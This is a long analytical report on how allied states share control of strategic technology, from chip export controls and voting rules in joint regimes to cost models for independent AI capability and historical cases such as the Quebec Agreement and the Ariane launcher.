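# How allies share control of advanced technology: joint security regimes and their design

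## What a joint technology-security regime is and what a governing role means

No single country controls the supply chain for the most advanced artificial intelligence chips. American firms design most of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest circuitry. Japanese firms supply other equipment that chip factories depend on, and most of the factories that make the processors and their memory are in Taiwan and South Korea. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its customer. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep such chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. It cannot do this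 alone for long, because a buyer turned away by an American firm may find a Dutch, Japanese or Korean seller. After the first rules came out, a US official told Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

In this report, a joint technology-security regime is a standing arrangement that states in this position sometimes set up to control, build or operate a technology together because it matters for their security. Its leading state is the member that holds most of the technology and could act without the others, though it would lose something by doing so. The other members can follow the leading state's decisions, try to develop an independent capability (a version of the technology that they build and control without the leading state), or ask for a governing role, which is a recognised part in the regime's decisions, meaning one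 that the other members have agreed to. The Netherlands, for example, has influence over chip policy simply because ASML is Dutch, but that influence would be a governing role only if the other members agreed to it.

### What the members decide together

Some regimes exist to deny a technology to outsiders. Their main instrument is the export control, a legal requirement to obtain a licence before selling or transferring a listed item abroad. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to the Cold War committee CoCom, members agree on lists of military and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), and each government applies the lists through its own law. The members own nothing jointly. Each ally contributes by restricting its own sales, and its bargaining power comes from its ability to keep selling. One careless supplier, inside or outside the agreement, can undo much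 of the effect of the others' restraint.

Other regimes build or operate shared systems or plants. Intelsat ran a satellite system for its members, and Britain, Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium through a joint company, Urenco. Allies contribute money, sites or know-how, and they argue about who pays, who gets the work and who may use the product. A member that leaves can stop paying but usually cannot take back its share of the plant.

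A regime can also govern when a weapon or system is allowed to operate. The classic device is the dual key, under which a system works only if two or more parties each authorise it. Such a regime may have only minutes to decide whether to launch a missile, whereas a licensing committee can deliberate for months. It can fail by letting a weapon operate without an ally's consent or by preventing its use when the ally most needs it.

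One technology can raise all these questions at once. Partners in an enrichment plant must also agree on who else may buy its centrifuges. A government with a large say in running the plant may have little say in the sales policy, or the reverse.

### Kinds of export control

CSIS distinguishes four kinds of control in American practice. A list-based control applies to the item. The government publishes a list of goods, software and technologies that exporters need a licence to send to certain destinations. An end-user control applies to the buyer, as with the US Entity List, which names firms and institutions, including Huawei, whose suppliers need a licence. An end-use control applies to the purpose, so even an unlisted part needs a licence if it will go into a weapon of mass destruction or, under the American rules of October 2022, into advanced chip production in China. A services control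 applies to what people and companies do, so an American engineer may need a licence to help a Chinese chip factory even when no listed item is transferred.

Extraterritorial control is the term that bears most directly on allies. It means a state's claim to license sales by foreign firms, for instance because the product contains the state's technology or was made on machines that do. The American version is the Foreign Direct Product Rule. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended it to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin integrated circuit, and it counted a chip as American-origin if American machines had helped to make it. CSIS reads that definition as covering effectively every chip in the world. Such a rule lets US officials decide what a Dutch or Japanese firm may sell without the Dutch or Japanese government having any part in the decision.

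### From being told to holding a key

Governing roles differ greatly in strength. In rough order, from weakest to strongest:

1. Informed: the ally learns of a decision and has no part in it. Wassenaar members notify one another of certain licences they have refused, and the refusals stand whatever the others think of them.
2. Consulted: the ally may argue its case first, and then the leading state decides. In 1962 the United States and Britain undertook to consult their NATO allies before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances allowed.
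3. Voting: the ally's preference goes into a count. In ITER, the international fusion reactor project, the European Union has 45 percent of the votes against about 10 for any other member, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*.
4. Able to veto: the ally can stop a decision alone. Any Wassenaar member can keep a new item off the control lists, because an addition needs the consent of all.
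5. Holding a key: the system does not work without the ally's own act. For the American Thor missiles based in England from 1959, a British and an American officer each had a key. A cryptographic key does the same job with a secret code.

The step from a veto to a key is larger than it looks, because a veto works only as long as the other members obey the rule, while a key works even if they don't want to comply, at least until somebody finds a way to bypass it. But vetoes and keys can only stop things. An ally with a vote can sometimes join a majority and get something done that the leading state dislikes, so the order above is only a rough ranking.

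Members may have one vote each, or voting may be weighted, with some members having more votes than others, usually in line with contribution or use. A simple majority is more than half of the votes. A supermajority is a higher threshold, such as two thirds, required for specified decisions. Unanimity requires every member's vote, and consensus usually means that no member objects, often without a formal count. A blocking minority is a group of members that can stop a decision by refusing to support it. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* attributes the problems with existing systems to the difficulty of finding a rule that lets the group decide efficiently and also protects each member's legitimate interests.

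### Why a seat need not confer power

In a hypothetical regime with 100 votes, the leading state has 55 and three allies have 25, 12 and 8. Under a simple majority, the leading state can pass any motion alone. If the threshold is 60, it needs one ally, and any of them will do, so the ally with 8 votes has as much influence over the result as the ally with 25. If the threshold is 65, the smallest ally can no longer change any result, even though it still has its seat and 8 percent of the votes. Its votes and the leading state's add up to only 63, and if either larger ally joins the leading state, the motion passes without it. The leading state can block any motion under all three rules, because the allies together have only 45 votes.

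So a share of the votes is a poor measure of control until one knows the threshold and the other shares. Members may also decide without voting. Payton (2010) observes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules in their charters, yet many often decide by consensus. An ally can then object in principle, but it has to do so openly, against a partner whose goodwill it may soon need. Powerful states also have informal channels of influence. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, an article by political scientists on the blog The Loop, points to these states' privileged access to an organisation's staff and their greater ability to build majorities.

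The committee may also have the wrong remit. If it only advises on controls and the leading state issues the licences, the ally can vote only on recommendations. Even a binding veto covers only what passes through the committee. A leading state that keeps an extraterritorial rule in reserve can lose a decision there and then impose much the same restriction on its own. It would lose some allied goodwill by doing so, and how much it would lose is a better guide to the ally's position than the ally's formal seat on the committee. A fair test of any governing role is whether the leading state would ever have to act differently because of it.

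### The rational design account

The best-known general explanation of why regimes have such different rules comes from *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, which opened a 2001 special issue of the journal *International Organization*. The article starts from the premise that states set up institutions to further their own goals and design them accordingly, so differences in design are not random. It defines institutions as explicit, negotiated arrangements that "prescribe, proscribe, and/or authorize behavior", which covers all the regimes described above.

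They compare institutions along five dimensions. Membership is who belongs and on what conditions. Scope is which issues the arrangement covers, such as chips alone or chips along with the machines and minerals used to make them. Centralisation is how far a single body carries out tasks such as collecting information or settling disputes. Control is how the members make collective decisions, and the three authors study it mainly through voting rules. Flexibility is how the arrangement copes with surprises, whether through escape clauses or planned renegotiation. Control and centralisation can vary separately. A regime may have a large secretariat that one state directs, or no secretariat and a veto for every member.

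Four features of the situation are supposed to explain the choices: how strongly each member is tempted to cheat (the enforcement problem), disagreement over which agreement to adopt when everyone wants one (the distribution problem), the number of states involved and the inequalities among them, and uncertainty about what others are doing, what they want, or how the world will turn out. These features yield sixteen conjectures, six of them about membership and control. The issue's other contributors tested the conjectures in eight studies, and Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) tallied the results in the closing article, *Rational Design*.

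| Conjecture | Reasoning | Result in the eight studies |
|---|---|---|
| Membership narrows as the temptation to cheat grows | A club can keep its benefits from those who will not pay | All three studies that took it up went against it |
| Membership narrows as states grow less sure of one another's aims | A costly entry requirement puts off states that intend to break the rules | Two supported it |
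| Membership widens as disputes over the division of gains sharpen | More members make more trade-offs possible and dilute rivalries between pairs | Two supported it, a third weakly |
| Each member's control shrinks as numbers grow | If everyone can block, little passes | The only study to test it went against it |
| Control becomes more unequal as contributions do | Large contributors demand more say, and the others grant it to keep them in | One gave modest support |
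| Members keep more power to block as the future becomes less certain | Cautious states want protection from surprises | Two supported it |

Narrow membership did not help with cheating, partly because states rarely expel one another and partly because the likely offender is often a state the agreement needs. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of a river: if German factories pollute it and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement without Germany is useless. The same is true of a denial regime that leaves out a major supplier. Where members share secrets or weapons, though, exclusion does protect them, and the original conjecture may hold up better. The study that contradicted the conjecture on numbers dealt with civil aviation after the Second World War, where governments kept individual control even though many states took part. Koremenos and colleagues attribute this to the high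 cost in sovereignty, since air transport mattered to states both as a symbol and for their security. Governments would probably be at least as reluctant to give up control over satellites or enrichment.

The conjecture that control follows contribution matters most for an ally deciding whether to join. Large contributors do demand control on this basis. In *Reconciling Power and Equality*, O'Neill and Peleg (2000) found that in disputes over voting rules, rich states repeatedly claim more power because they pay more, and poor states answer by appealing to sovereign equality. Koremenos and colleagues support the conjecture with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If the members of a voting body join a coalition one at a time, a member's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the invented regime above,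 with a threshold of 60, the value is three quarters for the leading state and one twelfth for each ally, so contributions of 25 and 8 give the same control. With a threshold of 65, it is two thirds for the leading state, one sixth for each of the two larger allies and zero for the smallest. Control does become more unequal as contributions do, but only loosely, and the threshold may matter more to an ally than the percentage it contributes.

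Two of the conjectures also conflict when states contribute unequally to a technology and the technology is unpredictable, because one favours a dominant leading state and the other favours giving every state a veto. The one study that supported the conjecture about contributions describes an arrangement that combined the two. In the European Payments Union of 1950, which settled trade balances among European states, the United States supplied the hard currency and wanted firm control over European economic policies. It got majority rule on the managing board, but the Europeans got limits on the board's authority, and each government could veto the board's decisions in a parent organisation.

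### Power and habit

The main criticism of this account is that it leaves out too much of what shapes institutions. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of “Rational Design”*, argues that it neglects power, existing institutions, and ideas. It covers only arrangements that states negotiate, not those that a strong state imposes. He also finds the tests limited. Only two of the eight studies dealt with security, one on treaties about prisoners of war and the other on NATO's criteria for new members, and nine of the sixteen conjectures came up in two studies or fewer. Koremenos and colleagues count nearly 70 percent of all their findings as strongly positive, but they call the four findings on control "sparse".

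The three authors reply that power is not obviously correlated with their explanatory variables, so leaving it out need not distort the results. Duffield answers that power helps determine how severe the problems of distribution and enforcement are in the first place. His argument seems stronger, and an example in the authors' own closing article supports it. When states negotiated the International Monetary Fund, where votes follow contributions, American officials used their bargaining strength to cap the largest contribution at what Congress was willing to authorise, so that no other state could end up with more control than the United States. Control at the Fund does follow contribution, as the conjecture predicts, but the most powerful state had set the limit on contributions.

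The role of habit is clearer in chip controls. Governments that want to coordinate their controls already have the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was designed for other purposes. Russia is a member, adding items to the control lists requires consensus, and the founding document rules out controls aimed at any particular state. CSIS estimates that a new item can take up to three years to reach the lists, even in favourable conditions. Allies designing a chip regime today would not choose these rules. But most allied governments developed their export control laws around Wassenaar and similar agreements, and few have legal powers comparable to those of the United States.

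## Why an ally might share control instead of building its own

Rules like these matter only to a state that wants to join the regime. An ally can contribute in return for a governing role, build its own version of the technology, or remain a customer, taking what the leading state is willing to supply with no say in the terms. Remaining a customer costs little, and many allies already accept this arrangement for satellites, software and AI models. Joining therefore has to be better than both alternatives, not just cheaper than building an independent capability.

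### The three options in numbers

Let B be the value to the ally of having the capability when it needs it. Building its own costs C and succeeds in time with probability p, so it is worth pB − C on average. Joining costs s, the ally's share of the joint costs, and gives it access that the regime will honour with probability a, so joining is worth aB − s. An ally that is only a customer contributes nothing to the joint costs, and its access holds with probability a₀, so its position is worth a₀B.

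If, purely for illustration, B = 200, p = 0.7, C = 100 and s = 15, building is worth 0.7 × 200 − 100 = 40. Joining is worth 200a − 15, which exceeds 40 when a is above 0.275. An ally whose only alternative was to build should therefore accept a seat even in a regime that would fail it seven times out of ten, because the seat costs 15 and the project costs 100.

Remaining a customer is much harder to improve on. If the leading state honours a customer's access half the time, remaining a customer is worth 100, and a seat is better only if it raises that chance above 0.575. The table shows how the comparison changes with the leading state's reliability.

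| Chance that a customer's access holds (a₀) | Value of remaining a customer | Best alternative to a seat | A seat pays if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | Building (40) | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 100 | Remaining a customer (100) | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 180 | Remaining a customer (180) | 0.975 |

A governing seat is worth (a − a₀)B − s more to an ally than being a customer, which is the value of the more reliable access it brings, minus s. If the seat doesn't make access more reliable, the ally loses 15 by taking it. The formula leaves out only influence over use. An ally may care who else gets the technology, or what the leading state does with it, even if its own access was never in doubt. If that influence is worth 10, the threshold in the middle row falls from 0.575 to 0.525. In the bottom row, where the leading state is already a dependable supplier, influence is almost the only reason to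 join.

Generous treatment of outsiders therefore weakens the case for membership. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint, US-led project to build AI that could do essentially all economically useful human work. Countries that stayed outside but agreed not to train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) would still get cheap, restricted access and a share of the equity. That may be good policy, since it gives outsiders a reason not to race or steal, but it also raises a₀, so a cautious ally might prefer to stay outside in good standing.

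In the model, an ally's threat to build its own technology is a bluff when a₀ is 0.5, because leaving the talks and building would make it 60 worse off than continuing to buy. Building becomes the better choice only when a₀ drops below 0.2. A leading state that cuts off its customers, or talks about doing so, can push them below that threshold.

The hardest number to estimate is a₀. Access is most likely to fail when the two governments disagree about something important, which is also when the ally most needs a capability it can count on. Years of reliable supply in quiet times are weak evidence of how access would hold up in such a dispute. Access can also fail without a dispute, because when computing capacity is short, some customers have to wait, and they have no say in who does. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's finance chief as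 saying in October that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply".

### Why small members pay less than their share

The model takes the price s as given, but in practice members argue about it. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) is the standard account of how they do so. It treats an alliance as a producer of a public good, which nobody can practically withhold from a member who has not paid, or which one more member can enjoy at little extra cost. Its main example is deterrence. If American forces deter an attack on Western Europe, they protect Belgium whatever Belgium spends.

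Their imaginary allies are called Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each unit of defence costs 10. Big Atlantis values the first four units at 30, 18, 12 and 8. Little Atlantis, which is half the size, values them half as much, at 15, 9, 6 and 4. Alone, Big would buy three units and Little would buy one. As allies, they share whatever either buys, and Big still buys three. Little buys nothing, because it gets those three free and values a fourth at only 4. Big therefore gets two thirds of the benefit but pays the full cost. The alliance also has too little defence, because a fourth unit would be worth 12 to the two countries together but neither will pay 10 for it alone.

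Real burdens are less lopsided than this, partly because free protection leaves the small ally with more money for everything, including some defence. Olson and Zeckhauser also note that in extreme danger a country may put everything it gains from its allies' efforts back into defence. Britain kept up its own war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American strength grew. In ordinary times, though, they expect larger members to spend a larger share of their income, and they tested this on the 14 NATO members with military budgets in 1964. The United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between a country's size and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match, which is statistically significant but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Portugal, the second smallest of the 14, spent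 7.7 percent, more than any member except the United States.

Olson and Zeckhauser's main qualification is that a country has its own reason to pay for forces that also serve a purely national purpose. Their example is Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The larger such private benefits are, the less the small members underpay and the smaller the overall shortfall. They draw the odd conclusion that an alliance whose members distrust one another may end up with larger forces, since each keeps some troops to guard against its partners.

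Excludable benefits, which a regime can withhold from members that do not contribute, also discourage free-riding. A regime that runs an enrichment plant or a data centre can turn away a member that has not contributed, but one that keeps chipmaking machines out of China cannot exclude anyone, because every ally gains from China's slower progress whether or not it gave up any sales. The theory suggests that members will contribute too little mostly in the second kind of regime. Chip controls fit the theory imperfectly, though. Little Atlantis can free-ride because Big Atlantis can supply the same defence, but nobody else can supply ASML's most advanced machines, so the Netherlands cannot keep selling them and rely on a larger ally to compensate.

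The ability to exclude allies also reverses the bargaining positions. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that small members have the advantage in a defensive alliance. The large member values the common defence too much to withhold its share, and it cannot credibly threaten to abandon an ally whose fall would strengthen the enemy. By contrast, a leading state that supplies computing power can cut off one customer with little harm to itself. This gets allies to contribute, and it is also why they want a say. In the terms of the model, a regime that can exclude states lowers a₀ for those outside it and can then demand contributions in return for membership.

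According to a footnote in the same article, some members may contribute more in return for influence over the alliance's policy, while others may give up influence in order to contribute less. Members that get the policy they want then value the common good more and contribute still more, while those that gave way value it less and contribute less. So a leading state that wants its allies to contribute may have to let them shape the alliance's policy.

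### What independence in AI costs in 2026

For artificial intelligence, C is very large, and most of the money so far is private and American. The spending plans for 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors in October add up to $720 to $740 billion for data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

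The European Union has the most ambitious joint public programme among the allies. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI models. Qazinform's *EU opens race to build next generation AI Gigafactories* puts the budget at up to €10 billion of EU and national money, with at least €20 billion more expected from private investors. Only about €1 billion was committed when the bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The rest of the EU's own share, about €4 billion, depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that governments have not yet agreed, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting.

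Other allies' programmes, as first announced, were roughly similar in size or smaller. Canada's 2024 federal budget promised C$2 billion over five years for AI computing, and Britain's 2025 compute plan promised up to £2 billion by 2030. Japan announced a much larger sum in late 2024, ¥10 trillion by 2030, but this covered both chips and AI.

PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that five American firms, the same four plus Oracle, spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, or roughly $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, they would match the whole European programme, private money included, in about two weeks, and the €1 billion already committed in half a day.

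The comparison exaggerates what an ally would need to spend. The American firms are building for customers worldwide, and some of their spending is unrelated to AI. A government that wanted one frontier model for its own purposes could spend far less. But it would have to keep spending, because a model at the frontier this year will not be there in two years. The formal model treats C as a one-time cost, but for AI it is closer to a recurring one.

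These figures also weaken an older argument for joint projects, which is that allies can share the cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, and listed cost-sharing first among its advantages. At the time, a frontier training run cost between $10 million and $100 million. He expected the computing clusters of 2030 to need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, and thought that a company building one would be "betting the company". Four companies now spend that much in a year without help from any allied government. If Washington wants allies in a joint project today, their money is probably not the main reason, so they have less to offer in exchange for a governing role than Belfield supposed. Allied money could matter again if investors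 become less willing to fund this spending. PYMNTS found that the five firms spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in, and cites a November survey in which 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

Even a well-funded ally might not end up independent. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help supply the gigafactories, so a European data centre would still buy its most important part from American companies. This dependence lowers the chance of success, p. Suppose an ally's engineers have a 0.7 chance of success if the chips arrive, and the chips arrive half the time. Then p is 0.35, and building is worth 0.35 × 200 − 100 = −30. An ally that fears an American cut-off gains little from a project that the same cut-off would stop,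 though chips already installed would keep working.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

In AI, an ally without access now has an alternative, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. The best of them are some months behind the frontier. Belfield expected rising costs to rule out open-source projects at the frontier, but companies with large budgets have since trained strong models and released the weights for free.

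Let F be the value of the fallback when access fails. If F is 120, a customer whose access holds half the time has 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 120 = 160, up from 100. A seat must now raise reliability by more than s/(B − F), or 15/80, so a has to exceed 0.6875 instead of 0.575. The effect on building is worse. An ally's own project, with the open model to fall back on if it fails, is worth 140 + 36 − 100 = 76, which is less than the 120 the ally would have without spending anything, even if the leading state had cut it off completely. A good free substitute therefore weakens the case for a seat and nearly eliminates the case for an independent frontier project.

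How much this matters depends on whether F is anywhere near 120. For translating documents or answering tax queries, a model several months old is probably almost as good as the newest one. For defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest one, those months may matter most, and F could be close to zero. Allies also can't be sure that new open models will keep coming. Nobody can recall weights that an ally has already downloaded, but developers can stop publishing new ones. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which will make American allies wary of using them in sensitive systems. Members of the project that Forethought proposes would ban frontier training outside it, and under such a ban the open models would fall further behind every year.

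A downloaded model also gives its user no influence over anyone else. Open weights can be an inexpensive fallback for an ally worried mainly about being cut off, but they don't address concerns about how the leading state will use its most powerful systems.

### What a partial capability can buy

An ally can also build something smaller than a full rival. Suppose a modest programme costs 20 and yields a system worth 60 when access fails, with no free substitute available. A customer with this programme has 100 + 30 − 20 = 110, against 100 without it, which is a small gain. But the programme may also change what the leading state will offer. Governments have used partial efforts this way before, as Britain did with its nuclear bomb and Europe with its Galileo navigation satellites.

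Forethought lists ways allies could pressure the United States to share control of an AI project. They could start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker set up to compete with American ones, or buy up chips and agree to use them only in an international project. Countries in the chip supply chain could refuse to sell lithography machines to the United States or threaten to supply China. Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but argues that they may not need to be very credible if the allies ask for little, since the United States would still control most decisions.

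That seems right, but it also limits what the threats can achieve. A leading state will concede about as much as it would lose if the threat were carried out, allowing for the chance that the ally is bluffing. A weak threat may get an ally consulted but is unlikely to get it a veto. The threat to supply China is weaker than it sounds, because a state that carried it out would be strengthening its own adversary. Olson and Zeckhauser made the same point about American threats to stop paying for NATO's defence.

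The best partial capability is probably one the leading state cannot do without. The Netherlands, for example, has never needed a frontier AI laboratory to influence chip policy. For an ally with no such asset, a small programme at least trains people who can judge what the leading state tells them, and lets the ally build more later.

### A coalition without the United States

Allies could also build together. In the model, if five equal allies split the cost of 100, each pays 20 and gains 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120, more than the 100 each gets by remaining a customer. With this option, they would need more from an American-led regime, and would prefer a seat in it only if that made access more than 67.5 percent reliable.

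According to Belfield, such a coalition could combine the chip supply chain of the Netherlands and East Asia, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Allies that withheld these from an American project would slow it down relative to China, which gives Washington a reason to include them. Forethought suggests a variant in which a small group of democracies forms a bloc first and then negotiates with the United States. The bloc would not have to build anything to give its members more bargaining power than they would have individually, and it could later check American power inside the joint project.

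Belfield himself calls an allied project without the United States "very much a second-best alternative". His main concern is defence. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for protection against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw it, they would have to defend themselves or rely on Britain and France to extend their nuclear umbrellas, and he finds both doubtful. The problem is worse because Taiwan and South Korea, whose chip factories would be the most important contribution to the coalition, are among the members least able to defy the United States. A coalition of Europeans and Canadians would be freer to act but would have far fewer resources.

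Coordination is the other difficulty, and Europe's gigafactories offer some evidence of it. Eighteen governments signed up to buy computing capacity together. Officials had once hoped to select the sites by the end of 2025, but the selection has been delayed repeatedly. The Commission moved the deadline for the larger sites from 12 November 2026 to 3 December, and then, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports, to 30 December. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the first delay very regrettable and said member states had asked for it so that they could arrange financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She also said the Commission had expected four or five expressions of interest and received 77, for 60 locations.

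Olson and Zeckhauser's theory helps explain that combination. A data centre brings jobs and capacity to the place that hosts it, so many places want one. European independence benefits everyone, but a coalition without the United States has no dominant member like Big Atlantis to pay for it. Private partners also have doubts. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes Deutsche Telekom as considering a bid but wary of the economics, and Fakti reports that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. None of this shows that a coalition would fail. But if friction and uncertain chip supply lowered p from 0.7 to 0.6, the joint project in the example would be worth 100, no more than remaining a customer, even before counting any response from the United States.

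So the coalition is worth more as a bargaining position than as a plan, which is roughly Belfield's own conclusion. He thinks its potential credibility might give allies some leverage "to encourage the US to include them properly". He expects a modest form of inclusion, in which the American government would be the main decision-maker and would notify or consult allies, who would have no formal decision rights. To protect their interests, allies could object, and leave if they were ignored.

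Being able to leave gives an ally only limited protection, because Belfield also expects the project's computing clusters to be in the United States, with the American national security community in charge of their security. An ally that left would leave behind whatever it had paid for. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed that large powers in a defensive alliance lose their best bargaining tool once they sign the treaty, since they can no longer threaten to leave a small ally undefended. When the data centre is on the leading state's soil, the ally's position is the one that weakens after signing, so it will get its best terms before it hands over its money, engineers or machines.

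## What allies did when they were refused or offered a share

Britain gave the United States much of what it knew about the atomic bomb before the two governments had agreed on terms. In March 1940 two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need as little as 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235, and the British research that followed helped persuade Washington to take the bomb seriously. When Roosevelt proposed a joint effort in October 1941, British officials thought they were ahead and replied coolly. By the following summer the Americans were spending far more than the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain should merge the projects while it still had something to contribute. By early 1943 the Americans could manage without British help, and they began to withhold information.

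### Britain and the bomb

The Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill approved on 19 August 1943, restored the exchange and gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces the text, in which the two governments promised not to use the bomb against third parties "without each other's consent". They also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to agree on the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement's meaning.

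The other terms were less generous. Scientists working in the same field could exchange information fully, but the committee had to approve, case by case, any exchange about the design and running of large plants, which was the knowledge an independent programme would most need. Churchill also gave up any claim to the industrial uses of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair.

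For the rest of the war, shared control did replace an independent capability. Britain put off building full-scale plants at home and sent its scientists to American laboratories. But another reason, stated in the agreement, was that duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Britain might therefore have made the same choice without a veto.

The consent clause was used once, in July 1945, when the British representative told the committee that his government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. A note in the American record, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, confirms that the agreement required Britain's consent. Churchill had given it with almost no discussion, so nobody found out what the Americans would have done if he had refused.

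The veto did not last long in peacetime. By the end of 1945 the committee was discussing a paper that would have freed Britain from the commercial clause but required only prior consultation instead of consent. The American war secretary pointed out that it would completely replace the Quebec terms, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian. The new terms never took effect. In August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred officials from passing nuclear weapons information to any foreign country. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, a still-secret deal between two leaders that Congress would have to honour. When leading senators learned in 1947 that Britain could veto the use of American bombs, they were appalled, and in January 1948 Britain gave up the veto in return for limited technical exchange.

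A year earlier, on 8 January 1947, Attlee's government had decided to build a British bomb. Ministers feared that the United States would return to isolationism and that Britain would cease to be a great power, and they resented that the Americans had stopped sharing. Britain tested its first device off Western Australia on 3 October 1952, with a yield of about 25 kilotons. Production was slow, and three years later Britain had ten bombs.

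Exclusion does not seem to have created the British wish for a bomb. Attlee set up his committee on nuclear policy on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, and by the end of that year it had approved a reactor to make plutonium, months before the McMahon Act.

The better evidence comes from 1949, when American officials offered to supply Britain with American-made bombs if it cut back its own programme. Britain would have had nuclear weapons sooner and more cheaply than by making them itself. The British chiefs of staff still rejected the offer, arguing that a first-class power should not depend on others for such a weapon, and proposed a smaller cut in return for American bombs. Opposition in Washington and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union, ended the talks in early 1950. The Americans had not offered to restore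 the veto, so the episode can't show whether a real share in control would have changed the chiefs' minds.

Being excluded from American work probably led Britain to decide sooner to build a bomb. It probably also delayed the bomb, because British engineers had to work out much that the Americans already knew. The exclusion strengthened the political case for nuclear independence too, since ministers could point out that the United States had already broken one agreement.

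Britain's 1954 decision to build a hydrogen bomb also stemmed from fear that the United States would start a war. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* quotes ministers who feared this more than American desertion. Lord Salisbury, a senior member of the cabinet, argued that without the weapon Britain could not restrain "impatient elements in Washington". He wanted a British bomb partly to influence American decisions, which is also the purpose of a governing role.

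Britain's work on its own nuclear weapons helped it regain access to American designs. It successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The following summer, Congress amended the McMahon Act to let the United States share weapon design information, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified. The Mutual Defence Agreement of 3 July 1958 then allowed the two countries to exchange designs, materials and technology. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, called it "the Great Prize". Britain adopted an American warhead design and later bought American missiles. It kept its own weapons and the authority to fire them, but it has depended on American technical support ever since. France, which got no comparable help in its early years, tested its own bomb in 1960 and can maintain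 its arsenal alone.

In this case the ally built an independent capability before it received a partial share. An ally that reads the 1958 law as a precedent will conclude that it should build something before asking for a share.

### Satellites and launchers

Access to space raised the same issue in a milder form, because the United States was willing to launch European satellites but attached conditions. In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites. They planned to launch them on Europa, a rocket that several European countries were developing together, but it never put a satellite into orbit and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973, which left only American rockets. Since the mid-1960s the United States had refused to help foreign communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat, in which Europe had negotiated a junior position in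 1964. It launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975 on the understanding that they would be experimental and carry no commercial traffic.

European governments approved a new launcher, Ariane, in July 1973. It first flew on Christmas Eve 1979, and by the late 1980s it was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites. French officials have often cited the Symphonie conditions as the reason for building Ariane.

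As with the British bomb, the wish for independence came before the American refusal. France had put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket in 1965, and the Europa programme had begun before anyone had designed Symphonie. The American conditions for launching Symphonie probably mattered most to the German government, whose officials doubted that Europe needed a rocket when it could buy American launches. The conditions weakened that argument and helped France, which was already determined to build a rocket, win Germany's support. Even so, Germany's contribution was part of a bargain in which France paid over 60 percent of the cost of Ariane and Germany got European backing for Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle.

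The conditions were meant to protect Intelsat from two experimental satellites, but they also hurt the United States by helping to create a competitor in the launch business. A total refusal would have been easier to justify on security grounds. Europeans could see that the conditions protected a commercial position, and they could reasonably expect the same conditions on every profitable satellite they built afterwards.

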